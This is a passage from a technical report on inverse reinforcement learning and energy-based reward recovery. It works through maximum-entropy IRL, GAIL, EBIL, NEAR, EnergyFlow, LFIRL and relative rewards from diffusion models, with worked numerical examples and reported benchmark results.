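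To find θ, we make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log probability is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z is the model's own average, so

gradient = expert's average features − model's average features

If the expert walks through less mud on average than the model, the gradient increases the penalty for mud. When the expert's and the model's averages match, the gradient is zero and the fitting is finished. Dai and Du give the same rule for a reward computed by a neural network. Each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the model's.

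The formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the probability of each transition, which they justify by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Dai and Du's equations show that this overvalues gambles. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. The average is 1, but the model uses the log of the average of the exponentials, which is 1.43, as if the agent had some influence over its luck. A later version, maximum causal entropy, uses the ordinary average.

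### Three muddy routes

Suppose three equally long routes lead to the exit, with 0, 1 and 2 muddy steps. An expert takes them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, so the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 muddy steps. The only feature is the number of muddy steps, and each one costs c. The model gives a route with m muddy steps a probability proportional to exp(−cm). Writing z for exp(−c), the averages match when

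(z + 2z²) / (1 + z + z²) = 0.4

This gives z ≈ 0.35 and c ≈ 1.06. Gradient updates gradually reach the same answer. At c = 0, the three routes are equally likely and the model averages one muddy step, 0.6 more than the expert. With a step size of one, the first update raises c to 0.6, which lowers the model's average to 0.62. The next update raises c to 0.82, and so on.

| | No mud | One muddy step | Two muddy steps |
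|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 68% | 24% | 8% |

The model ranks the routes correctly, and its percentages are nearly right. It also makes predictions for routes the expert never saw. If a fourth route with three muddy steps opened, the model would predict about a 3 percent chance that the expert takes it, while a table of the expert's past choices would have no entry for it.

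However, the expert is 3.5 times as likely to take the clean route as the route with one muddy step, and only twice as likely to take the route with one muddy step as the muddiest route. A fixed penalty per muddy step forces both ratios to be the same, about 2.9. Perhaps the expert mainly dislikes getting dirty at all. Adding a second feature, "any mud", makes the model fit exactly, with a penalty of 0.56 for getting dirty and 0.69 for each muddy step, but the designer has to think of that feature first.

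The fit also uses only the expert's average. Someone who took the clean route 60 percent of the time and the next one 40 percent, and refused the muddiest, would also average 0.4. The model would assign this person the same cost of 1.06 and still predict the muddiest route 8 percent of the time.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes taxi drivers chose. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched it to a map with over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given where each trip began and ended.

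On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one. A model that assumed drivers took the fastest route scored 72.4 percent, so the drivers evidently cared about more than time. The best competing method of inverse reinforcement learning scored 77.7 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

The competing model set the probability of each turn separately, according to the value of the best route that followed it, so equally good routes could get different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. In the maximum-entropy model, the shared street's soft Q-value is log 2 higher than that of the other first street because two good routes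 follow it instead of one, so the driver takes it two thirds of the time.

### The inner loop

Each gradient step requires the model's average features, which change whenever the reward does. We can list the probabilities for three routes, but the maze has 1.1 trillion possible sequences of twenty steps, so we use a shortcut from Ziebart and colleagues. A backward pass computes, for each cell, the sum of exp(return) over all the ways to continue from there. The log of that sum is the cell's soft value. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each cell. With 25 cells, four actions and twenty steps, each pass takes about 2,000 small calculations.

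This works only if a computer can list the states. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, it has to train a policy by reinforcement learning for the current reward, record what the policy does, adjust the reward slightly, and train again. If the fit takes a thousand updates, that is a thousand rounds of reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, write the problem as a contest:

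min over r, max over π: (return of π under r + entropy bonus) − (return of the expert under r)

The policy π improves under the current reward r, and r then changes to reduce the policy's advantage over the expert. Some methods save time by making only a few policy updates for each change of reward. Chen and colleagues consider even these loops computationally intensive and hard to stabilise. Their method avoids the loop by using the score of a diffusion policy trained on the demonstrations.

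**Guided cost learning**, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, was an early way to shorten the loop. As Dai and Du describe it, the computer keeps one policy throughout and improves it alongside the reward. That policy does not yet match the model, so the computer weights each trajectory by exp(return)/q, where q is the probability that the policy would produce it. This gives more weight to trajectories that the policy produces too rarely.

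The weights are reliable only if the policy already visits the important trajectories. In the mud example, suppose c is already correct at 1.06, but the policy takes the clean route only 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly. A set of 100 trial runs then has a 37 percent chance of missing the clean route. If it does, the estimated average would be about 1.26 muddy steps instead of 0.4, and the next update would increase c even though it was already correct. The policy therefore has to improve together with the reward.

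### Discriminators as rewards

Also in 2016, Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine showed that guided cost learning is a special case of a generative adversarial network. Such a network has two parts. A generator produces items, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an item is real. If real items have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is

D = p / (p + q)

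Finn and colleagues write p as exp(−E)/Z and build this formula into the discriminator. The generator is the policy, the real items are the expert's trajectories, and E is the negative return. Training the discriminator to tell expert from learner then fits the reward. We can recover the reward by rearranging the formula:

log(D / (1 − D)) + log q = −E − log Z

Adversarial training with this discriminator, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and fitting an energy-based model are therefore the same calculation. This calculation requires a policy whose probabilities q can be computed.

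Generative adversarial imitation learning (**GAIL**), which Ho and Ermon published in the same year, uses an ordinary discriminator without an energy function. The discriminator takes a single state and action as input, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as its reward. The learner's own runs supply the negative examples, so GAIL also corrects mistakes in states that the expert never visited, where behavioural cloning has no demonstrations to copy. If training succeeds, the learner visits each state and takes each action as often as the expert does. But Dai and Du note that the discriminator doesn't recover the expert's reward.

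The mud example shows why. With the best possible discriminator, GAIL's reward is log(1 + p/q), which depends on the learner as well as the expert. Treating each route as a single action, the rewards at three points in training might be:

| Learner's choices (no mud / one / two muddy steps) | No mud | One muddy step | Two muddy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.13 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.58 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
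| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first the reward is higher for the clean route. If the learner then takes that route too often, the reward becomes higher for mud, although the expert has not changed. When the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and the reward is constant, so a new robot trained on it would learn nothing about mud. Finn and colleagues' formula avoids this by adding log q back. In the bottom row, it gives a cost of 1.25 for the first muddy step and 0.69 for the second, the same costs as the exact fit with two features.

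The reward can also be the same for different behaviors at the start of training. Suppose a learner is choosing between a route with five muddy steps and one with six, and the expert takes neither. Then p and the reward are both zero for each route, so the learner can't tell which is less bad. A penalty for each muddy step would distinguish them immediately. Real discriminators are imperfect and vary smoothly, so their output usually gives some indication of which route is better, but how much depends on details of the network and its training. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial methods are sensitive to such choices. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, applies the formula of Finn and colleagues to single state–action pairs to obtain a reusable reward.

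### Training a diffusion model by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning can also train a diffusion model. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024) treat each denoising step as an action and the training images as an expert's demonstrations. They compare ordinary diffusion training to behavioural cloning, because the network learns to follow a prescribed path of a thousand or more small steps. With only ten steps, the sampler strays from that path and the images get worse.

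Yoon and colleagues train two models in turn. An energy-based model learns to give real images lower energy than generated ones, just as the mud model compares expert with learner. The sampler then learns to produce low-energy images, with a bonus for variety. Sending gradients back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and can be unstable, so they also train a value function. Given a partly denoised image, it predicts the final energy plus some penalties along the way. Each denoising step then only has to lower the predicted value of the image it produces.

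FID measures image quality as the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this training improved a ten-step sampler's FID from 35.85 to 3.19, about the same as the original model's 3.21 with 1,000 steps. On larger pictures of bedrooms, a four-step sampler scored 5.93, worse than the 5.22 that a competing fast method achieved in two steps.

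For learning goals, the most useful results come from switching off the bonus for variety. On a toy problem with eight clusters of points, this hardly changed the samples, whose distance from the data was 0.074 without the bonus and 0.068 with it. But it made the energy much worse at separating real points from random ones. Yoon and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and about 0.906 was the best possible, and the energy scored 0.898 with the bonus and 0.707 without.

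The difference was larger in finding defects in photographs of manufactured objects, where the energy scored 97.0% with the bonus and 67.9% without it on the same kind of measure. Without the bonus, the sampler visited only the regions of lowest energy, so the energy model got too few negative examples from elsewhere. A learner can therefore imitate its data well while the goal function learned alongside it is poor, and its behaviour alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Even a good energy of this kind measures only how typical an image is, which is a useful goal only if the data are examples of what somebody wants.

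The later paper *Value Gradient Sampler* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, keeps this method's value functions but starts from an energy known from physics, so the energy doesn't have to be inferred. The sampler moves random points along the gradient of the learned value until they settle into low-energy arrangements. On a simulated system of 55 interacting particles, it produced the best samples of the methods compared and was the fastest.

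Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the denoising network unchanged and train a small policy to adjust the sampling, for example by choosing the guidance strength at each step. They match the data distribution at each noise level directly, without learning a reward. On small ImageNet pictures, this took up to 18 times less compute than trying 512 settings one by one, though a search over 25 settings would have taken slightly less compute than their method. As in GAIL, a discriminator supplies the training signal and has to be retrained as the policy changes, so the method produces no reusable energy function.

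## Learning a reward by denoising demonstrations

In adversarial training, the reward has to change whenever the learner does. Several researchers avoid this by fitting a reward to the demonstrations alone, before training a learner. They fit it as they would a diffusion model, by adding noise to the expert's behavior and training a network to remove it.

### From the score to the Q-function

A short piece of algebra explains why removing noise can reveal a goal. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* states it as a theorem. Assume the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the soft Q-function and λ the temperature. Then

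log π(a | s) = Q(s, a)/λ − log Z(s)

The normalising constant Z(s) does not depend on the action, so it disappears when we differentiate with respect to the action:

∇ log π(a | s) = ∇Q(s, a)/λ

The left side is the score of the expert's actions, which a diffusion model learns from recordings of those actions. A network trained only to remove noise from the expert's actions therefore also learns the slope of the expert's Q-function.

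Suppose a robot in a corridor can choose its speed a, and at one spot the expert's speeds follow a bell curve around 2 with variance 0.25. The score is (2 − a)/0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the slope of Q is half the score, or 4 − 2a, so Q is −(a − 2)² plus a constant. Moving at speed 3 instead of 2 therefore lowers future reward by 1. We can't determine the constant from the slope, so we can rank speeds at this spot but can't tell whether the robot is better off here or somewhere else. We can't determine the temperature from the recordings either. If it were 5, the same recorded speeds would imply a reduction of 10, although the ranking of speeds would be the same.

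The identity also holds only approximately in practice, because the network learns the score of noisy actions. With noise of strength 0.5, the variance in the example doubles to 0.5 and the slope halves, so the cost appears to be 0.5. When Chen and colleagues tested the effect of noise on their own method, robots in the smallest of three mazes trained on the recovered reward reached the target 98 percent of the time with little noise, 87 percent with four times as much, and 68 percent with eight times as much.

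With little noise, however, the network is trained only on actions close to the expert's. Suppose an expert steers left around an obstacle 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent of the time. Near each choice, the slope is almost the same as it would be for an even split. The expert's preference for left affects the slope only in the gap between the two choices, where there are no recordings. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* proves that if the score is wrong by at most η everywhere, the energy difference between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. This keeps the error small for neighbouring actions where η is small, but η is not guaranteed to be small in a gap without data.

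The assumption about the expert is harder to check because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can verify how the actions in the usual robot-manipulation recordings were generated. If a human operator's hand habitually drifts left, the identity yields a reward for going left. The actions also have to vary continuously, as a speed does, so the identity doesn't apply to the maze robot, whose four moves have no slope between them.

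### EBIL: the energy first, then the policy

An early method of this kind is EBIL, which Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, train in two separate stages. First, a network E learns to give low energy to pairs of states and actions that are common in the demonstrations. If x is a recorded pair and y is the same pair with noise of strength σ, the loss is

‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖²

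The loss is the squared distance between the recorded pair and the best guess of it, which the denoising formula again gives as y − σ²∇E(y). Unlike most diffusion models, this network outputs the energy itself, so the energy can serve as a reward. In the second stage, Liu and colleagues freeze the network and train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a rescaled −E as the reward.

They justify this with a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's behaviour is from the expert's:

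divergence ≤ average energy − entropy of the policy + constant

An agent that maximises −E plus a bonus for randomness therefore minimises the right-hand side.

EBIL's energy is not simply −Q, because the recordings also show how often the expert was in each state. Using the soft value V, we can write

−E(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ + log(share of time the expert spends in s) + constant

The first term favours good actions, while the second favours places where the expert spends a lot of time, whether or not being there is useful. Suppose ten people walk through the maze from (1, 1) to (5, 5) by different routes. All ten pass through (1, 1), but perhaps only three pass through (3, 3), so a robot can get more reward per step by staying near the start than by crossing the middle.

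Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent on 4,000 desired positions in a plane. The data contained no actions. The agent moved back and forth near the starting point until they added a reward for exploring along the x-axis. Their bound does not rule this out, because they drop a term for the variety of states the agent visits when deriving it.

They then compared EBIL with GAIL and with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on simulated robots and a lunar lander, using four demonstrations per task. The table gives the true return of the trained agents.

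| | EBIL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre demonstrations | 1,041 | 1,673 | 127 | 1,407 |
| Walker2d, mediocre demonstrations | 2,335 | 329 | 216 | 2,637 |
| Hopper, good demonstrations | 2,402 | 3,118 | 3,399 | 3,286 |
| Walker2d, good demonstrations | 3,027 | 4,093 | 3,987 | 4,807 |
| LunarLander, good demonstrations | 238 | −86 | −66 | 255 |

With mediocre demonstrations, EBIL did far better than both adversarial methods on Walker2d but worse than GAIL on Hopper. With good demonstrations, it did worse than both methods on the two robots and better on the lander. The two comparisons were also scored differently. With mediocre demonstrations, Liu and colleagues reported results at the end of training, by which time the adversarial methods had sometimes lost an earlier success. With good demonstrations, they reported each method's best checkpoint. Instability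 is a real fault of adversarial training, and it lowers the end-of-training scores but mostly not the best-checkpoint scores.

A more accurate energy did not always make a better reward. On some tasks, a fully trained network gave almost no reward for behaviour unlike the expert's, so an agent starting out had little to guide it. A half-trained network gave smoother rewards, and agents learned more from it. Liu and colleagues trained the energy for 500 passes through the data on one robot and 6,000 on another. They could check that expert behaviour had lower energy than random behaviour, but found that this did little to help them improve the imitation.

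The rescaling also affects the goal. On tasks that end when the robot falls over, a reward that is always positive encourages the robot to stay up, while one that is always negative can encourage it to fall quickly. Liu and colleagues chose the scale and the constant separately for different tasks, so they set part of each goal by hand.

In a simple test on a line, where the expert takes short steps in the first half and longer ones in the second, EBIL's reward clearly matched the expert's behaviour. AIRL also learned a good policy, but its reward looked inverted. Liu and colleagues traced this to a term for the policy's randomness in the reward AIRL uses to train its policy. Without that term, the reward looked more reasonable.

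### NEAR: energies at several noise levels

EBIL adds noise of only one small strength, so its energy is largely untrained far from the demonstrations, where an agent spends most of its time early in training. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 50 strengths, from 0.01 to 20 times the natural spread of the data.

Diwan and colleagues use motion-capture recordings of people walking, running and doing martial arts as demonstrations. These show how the body moved but not which forces the muscles applied, so there are no actions to learn from. NEAR instead rates pairs of consecutive states. The network learns an energy whose gradient at each noisy pair matches the added noise divided by σ². This is EBIL's condition, rearranged. Diwan and colleagues then reverse the energy's sign, so that pairs closer to the recordings score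 higher, and use the result as the reward.

A simulated humanoid starts training with the reward for the strongest noise, which should give useful guidance even when the humanoid's movements are very poor. When its average reward has risen by a set percentage, the program switches to the next weaker noise, whose reward is harder to earn. If the average falls by that percentage, the program switches back.

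In the paper's formula, however, the reward at each noise level is one network's output divided by σ, and that output is the same at every level. Each switch to weaker noise therefore only multiplies every reward by about 1.17. This doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward, but it does affect learning, because Diwan and colleagues squash the reward into a fixed range and sometimes add a task reward to it. Switching may have made little difference in two of their three tests because it only rescales the reward. For walking, the average error in body position was 0.51 metres with switching and 0.49 without it, and for running it was 0.62 either way. For a crane pose from martial arts, switching reduced the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the results without it varied widely between runs.

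They compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors, the method from *AMP* (2021), in which a discriminator supplies the reward. The table gives the body position errors in metres.

| Motion (number of clips) | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 |
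| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The two methods performed about equally with many clips, and AMP was clearly better with only one. NEAR was closer to the human motion in smoothness on four of the six tasks. All these figures come from the 20 trajectories that earned the most reward, so they describe each method's better attempts.

According to Diwan and colleagues, the method is weaker with single clips because an energy function has to represent the whole distribution of expert motion, and one clip shows very little of it. A discriminator only has to tell the learner's motion from the expert's, which it can do with one example. The AMP paper had reported imitations of single clips that were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

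NEAR also has trouble when the recordings contain the same transition in both directions. If some people walked up a corridor and others walked down it, a step forward and the step back are equally typical, so a robot can alternate between them and collect the full reward without getting anywhere. Diwan and colleagues report that policies trained on such data tend to settle into this sort of locally optimal behaviour. They also found that the average reward often dropped suddenly when NEAR switched to a weaker noise level, especially late in training.

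The main argument for NEAR is that its energy network is fixed before the humanoid starts to learn. To show the problem with a changing reward, Diwan and colleagues paused an AMP policy partway through training and kept training its discriminator. The rewards varied widely even though the policy no longer changed. When they retrained the discriminator against a fixed policy, it learned to separate human from simulated motion perfectly within 75 updates, and then gave the policy almost no reward. Yet AMP performs about as well as NEAR, and Diwan and colleagues say the reason is still unclear. Training NEAR's energy network and policy also took slightly longer in total than training AMP on eight of nine tasks, for example 25 minutes instead of 18 for walking, although the energy network could be reused.

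### Motion rewards after NEAR

Later methods keep the frozen generative model but derive the reward from it differently. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the score-matching motion prior, a 2025 method. This method adds noise to the learner's motion at three fixed levels and has a frozen diffusion model predict the noise. It divides each prediction error by its running average to make the levels comparable. Errors are larger on unfamiliar motion, so the reward is exp(−κ × average error), where κ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

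*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, uses the model's correction as a target. Every fiftieth of a second, the computer takes the last 0.2 seconds of the humanoid's motion, adds noise and has the frozen model clean it up. The result resembles what the humanoid was doing but is closer to human motion. The closer the humanoid's motion is to the cleaned version, the more reward it earns. An engineer can inspect the cleaned version and apply the reward to only some parts of the body.

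The model behind FMP also takes the situation as an input, such as where a tennis ball should be hit and how soon. Cheng and colleagues point out that a well-formed swing at the wrong time looks natural but misses the target. With this input, one policy learned both forehand and backhand, and it worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. When they removed the input or used the task reward alone, no single policy learned both strokes. The learned reward covers how the humanoid moves, including the timing, but they still had to write the task reward for landing the ball themselves.

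### EnergyFlow: one number instead of arrows

EnergyFlow, the method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (May 2026), applies the score identity directly. An ordinary diffusion policy outputs an arrow for each action, showing which way to adjust it. EnergyFlow's network outputs one number, E(s, a), and the computer differentiates it to get the arrow. The loss is the usual one for denoising:

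σ² ‖−∇E(noisy action, s) + ε/σ‖²

Here ε is the random noise before scaling by σ. Once trained, the network generates an action by starting from pure noise and following −∇E for 20 steps. It can also rate any given action.

The arrows have to come from a single number because a non-conservative field implies preferences that go round in a circle. In the anticlockwise field (−y, x), for example, x and y could be two parts of an action, such as forward and sideways speed. Suppose three actions, A, B and C, are evenly spaced anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, and we compare each pair by adding up the slope along the straight line between them. Then B is 0.87 better than A, C is 0.87 better than B, and A is 0.87 better than C. No reward function can give the three actions values that satisfy all of these comparisons, so the arrows don't define a goal, although a sampler can still use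 them to produce plausible actions.

Arrows computed by differentiating a single number can't form such circles, because the total gain around any closed loop is zero. Some goal function therefore fits the arrows, but it may not be the expert's.

The paper also argues that the restriction helps in unfamiliar situations. For a network whose last layer is linear, it derives an upper limit on the extra error caused by limited data. This limit grows with the square root of the number of action dimensions for unrestricted arrows, but depends on how steeply the network's features change for conservative ones. That steepness can also increase with the number of dimensions, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error. The experiments are more direct evidence. When objects started further from their usual positions, EnergyFlow's success rate fell less than those of Diffusion Policy,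 a standard method that generates robot actions by denoising, and a similar method based on flows.

EnergyFlow imitated demonstrations slightly better than Diffusion Policy on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its average success rate was 93.8 percent on RoboMimic, against 91.2 percent for Diffusion Policy, and 92.5 percent on Meta-World, against 90.7 percent. Much of the gain came from the hardest tasks. The success rate rose from 77.2 to 84.2 percent for hanging a tool on a frame and from 76.4 to 82.6 percent for fitting a nut onto a peg, while several easier tasks were already near 100 percent. On a real robot, EnergyFlow also succeeded in every trial at putting a bottle in a box and opening a drawer. These results show that a network can output a single energy and still imitate well, but they don't test whether the energy works as a reward.

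### Raw and centred energy

To test that, the experimenters trained new agents by reinforcement learning on two RoboMimic tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. With −E as the reward, the agents improved at first and then stalled. With a **centred** version, they came close to the success of agents trained on an oracle reward, a detailed reward based on the true task. The centred reward is

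average energy of random actions in s − E(s, a)

The computer estimates the average from 16 random actions. Suppose the expert's action has energy 10 in state A and 2 in state B, and random actions average 14 in A and 3 in B. The raw reward for the expert's action is −10 in A and −2 in B, so an agent would try to reach B and stay there. But this difference may be an accident of training, because the score determines the energy only up to a constant for each state. The centred reward subtracts the action's energy from the average, which gives 14 − 10 = 4 in A and 3 − 2 = 1 in B, so any constant added to every energy in one state cancels out.

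Centring removes the arbitrary constants, which is a more likely explanation for its effect than the one the paper gives. The paper's explanation is that the raw energy rewards staying in common states, while the centred energy rewards transitions that make progress. That fits EBIL better than EnergyFlow, because EBIL's energy includes the share of time the expert spends in each state. EnergyFlow learns only which actions the expert prefers within a state, and its centred reward depends only on the current state and action, so it doesn't measure transitions.

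Centring still leaves some differences between states. In the example, the agent now earns more in A, where choosing well matters more. Under the theorem's assumption, subtracting the soft value instead of the plain average would give a reward for which the expert's policy is best. The centred reward only approximates that one. The best results came from adding the centred reward to a simple reward for completing the task, which somebody still has to define.

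The energy's accuracy again depended on low noise. On the nut task, agents trained on the centred reward succeeded about 95 percent of the time with the energy evaluated at a very low noise level, and 73 percent with a level halfway through the noise schedule.

### LFIRL: from the Q-function to the reward

Even a perfectly calibrated Q-function differs from a reward, because it already includes the expected rewards from later steps. An agent that received Q as its reward at every step would count the same future reward repeatedly. Chen and colleagues therefore recover a reward for each step. They call their method loop-free inverse reinforcement learning (LFIRL), because it never trains a policy to improve the reward. LFIRL first trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, then runs three stages, each using the finished output of the one before.

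The first stage trains a network Q̂ with the loss

‖score − ∇Q̂/λ‖² + w × max(0, ξ − [Q̂(expert's action) − Q̂(nearby action)])

The first term makes the slope of Q̂ match the diffusion policy's score. The second, with weight w, asks for the expert's action to be better than slightly altered versions of it by a margin ξ. A second network then learns the soft value V by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q̂ − V)/λ. This average is lowest when exp(z) averages 1, which gives

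V = λ log(average of exp(Q̂/λ))

This is the soft maximum from the start of the report, except that it averages over the actions instead of summing over them, and the computer never has to list them all.

The second stage estimates a constant b(s) for each state, because matching slopes fixes only the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Suppose a robot goes from A to B and from B to the exit, with a reward of 1 for entering the exit and a discount factor γ of 0.9. At a temperature near zero, the true Q-values of these two steps are 0.9 and 1, but the first stage might return 2 and 5. The reward for a step is its Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state. We would then calculate rewards of 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 for the first step and 5 for the second, when the true rewards are 0 and 1. Adding constants of −1.1 at A and −4 at B to the Q-values would correct this.

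The demonstrations don't reveal those constants, so LFIRL chooses them by a rule. It looks for values of b that make the squared rewards small along recorded transitions, keeps b itself small, and sets the Q-value to zero wherever a task has ended. This rule expresses a preference for small rewards, and need not find the true constants. After adding b, the computer estimates V again. In the third stage, it trains a reward network to match

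r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(next state)

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The true reward is available in these tasks, so they could compare each recovered reward with it on the same states and actions. The table gives averages over the six tasks. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between two rewards is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree.

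| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL (maximum likelihood, without a discriminator) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO (adversarial, with a diffusion model) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |

LFIRL scored highest on five of the six tasks by each measure. But a reward that correlated highly with the true one did not always produce a capable agent. In the largest maze, the recovered reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.84, slightly higher than in the smallest, but agents trained on it reached the target only 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in the smallest.

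Avoiding the loop also saved time. Including the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze and 1.87 hours on the kitchen task, while the fastest competing methods took 1.38 and 3.33 hours. Across the six tasks, it was roughly two to three times as fast. These are the times needed to obtain a reward, and a user who wants a working robot still has to train a policy on it.

When Chen and colleagues left out the constants b(s), results got worse on all the tasks they tested. Results also got worse with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns the Q-function from the neighbourhood of recorded expert actions, so the method needs those actions to be dense. Each maze had 2,000 demonstrations and the block and pen tasks had 200 each, but the kitchen task had only 19.

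LFIRL was also sensitive to the margin ξ. In the smallest maze, agents succeeded 98 percent of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57 percent with 0.5 and 61 percent with 2. A user without a true reward or success measure to test against would have trouble finding the right value.

The designer also chooses a reference policy, which describes how the expert would act with no goal. By default, it treats all actions as equally likely. But if people tend to walk slowly anyway, a slow expert may have no preference for slowness, and a reference policy that reflects this tendency would account for it. In tests on simulated robots, replacing the uniform reference with an untrained policy's bell curve over actions reduced the return on one robot from 285 to 208 and raised it on another from 3,414 to 3,868. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy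 from the reward.

### What each method needs and produces

All four methods learn their goal function without a discriminator. They differ in the recordings they require and in how much work remains afterwards.

| | Recordings | Use of the environment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBIL | Expert states and actions, or states alone | Needed to train the policy | A fixed energy for states and actions, and a policy |
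| NEAR | Consecutive expert states, without actions | Needed to train the policy | A reward for transitions, and a policy |
| EnergyFlow | Expert states and continuous actions | Not needed for imitation, but needed to train a new agent on the energy | A policy and an energy that ranks actions within a state |
| LFIRL | Expert transitions with continuous actions, plus recordings of the reference policy | Not needed during reward learning, but needed to train an agent on the reward | A reward for each step |

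NEAR and its successors are the natural choice for someone who has only video-like recordings of movement, since the other methods normally use actions. EnergyFlow is the most convenient for someone who mainly wants a robot to imitate and would also like a rating of its actions. LFIRL comes closest to the original aim of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to learn a reward that another agent can use, but it relies on the most assumptions about how to fill in what the demonstrations leave out. It trains offline, but someone has to run the reference policy beforehand to collect the additional recordings.

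There is little independent evidence about these methods. The closest to a replication is the EnergyFlow paper, which includes EBIL and NEAR among its baselines. On RoboMimic, EBIL succeeded 61.7 percent of the time and NEAR 66.5 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for EnergyFlow. But the paper's appendix describes an adversarial version of EBIL, in which the energy keeps changing as the policy learns. Liu and colleagues designed EBIL to avoid that, so EBIL's low score is not a fair test of their method.

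## Extracting a goal function by comparing two diffusion models

A model trained only on an expert's behaviour learns the goal mixed with everything else in the recordings, such as the walls of a maze. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) isolates the goal by comparing two diffusion models. The base model learns from undirected behaviour, such as walks between random points in the maze, and the expert model learns from behaviour directed at one goal, such as walks that all end at the exit. The walls affect both models alike, so their effect largely cancels in the comparison, and most of the remaining difference comes from the goal.

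### From two scores to one reward

Diffuser multiplies a model of recorded behaviour by a function that expresses the goal. Nuti and colleagues start with both distributions and look for the function that turns one into the other:

ρ(τ) = log p_expert(τ) − log p_base(τ) + constant

The paper calls ρ the **relative reward**. If the constant is zero, a trajectory ten times as likely under the expert model as under the base model gets a reward of 2.3 (the natural log of 10), and one equally likely under both gets zero.

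Diffusion models don't output these probabilities, but they do output scores. Differentiating the formula gives

∇ρ(x, t) = expert's score at (x, t) − base model's score at (x, t)

where x is a noisy trajectory and t is the noise level. Where both models' arrows point away from a wall, they cancel. Where only the expert's arrow points towards the exit, it remains.

The relative reward has a separate version for each noise level, so adding its gradient, ∇ρ, to the base model's score gives the expert's score exactly. A hand-written goal energy lacks these versions, so guidance with it is approximate. Nuti and colleagues prove that no smooth guidance other than ∇ρ makes the base model reproduce the expert's whole denoising process.

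If both models' arrows form conservative fields, so does their difference. We can then compute ρ by choosing a reference point and adding up the slope along any path from it. Every path gives the same total, and changing the reference point only adds a constant, so ρ is unique up to a constant at each noise level. EnergyFlow left a separate unknown constant in every state because it learned slopes only between actions. Here x is a whole trajectory, so the same constant applies to all trajectories and doesn't change their ranking.

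Real networks make errors, and their arrows need not be conservative. Nuti and colleagues therefore look for the projection, which is the conservative field with the smallest squared distance from the difference between the two models. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a trajectory, and the difference is the arrow (1, 0) plus a slight rotation, 0.2 × (−y, x). If the data lie evenly around the origin, the projection is (1, 0). The rotation is removed because it can't be the gradient of any reward.

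### Training the reward network

A network for ρ learns by minimising the average of

‖∇ρ(xₜ, t) − (expert's score − base model's score)‖²

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of recorded trajectories and add noise of random strengths.
2. Run both frozen diffusion models on the noisy trajectories and subtract their scores.
3. Differentiate the reward network with respect to its input, and adjust its weights to bring this gradient closer to the difference.

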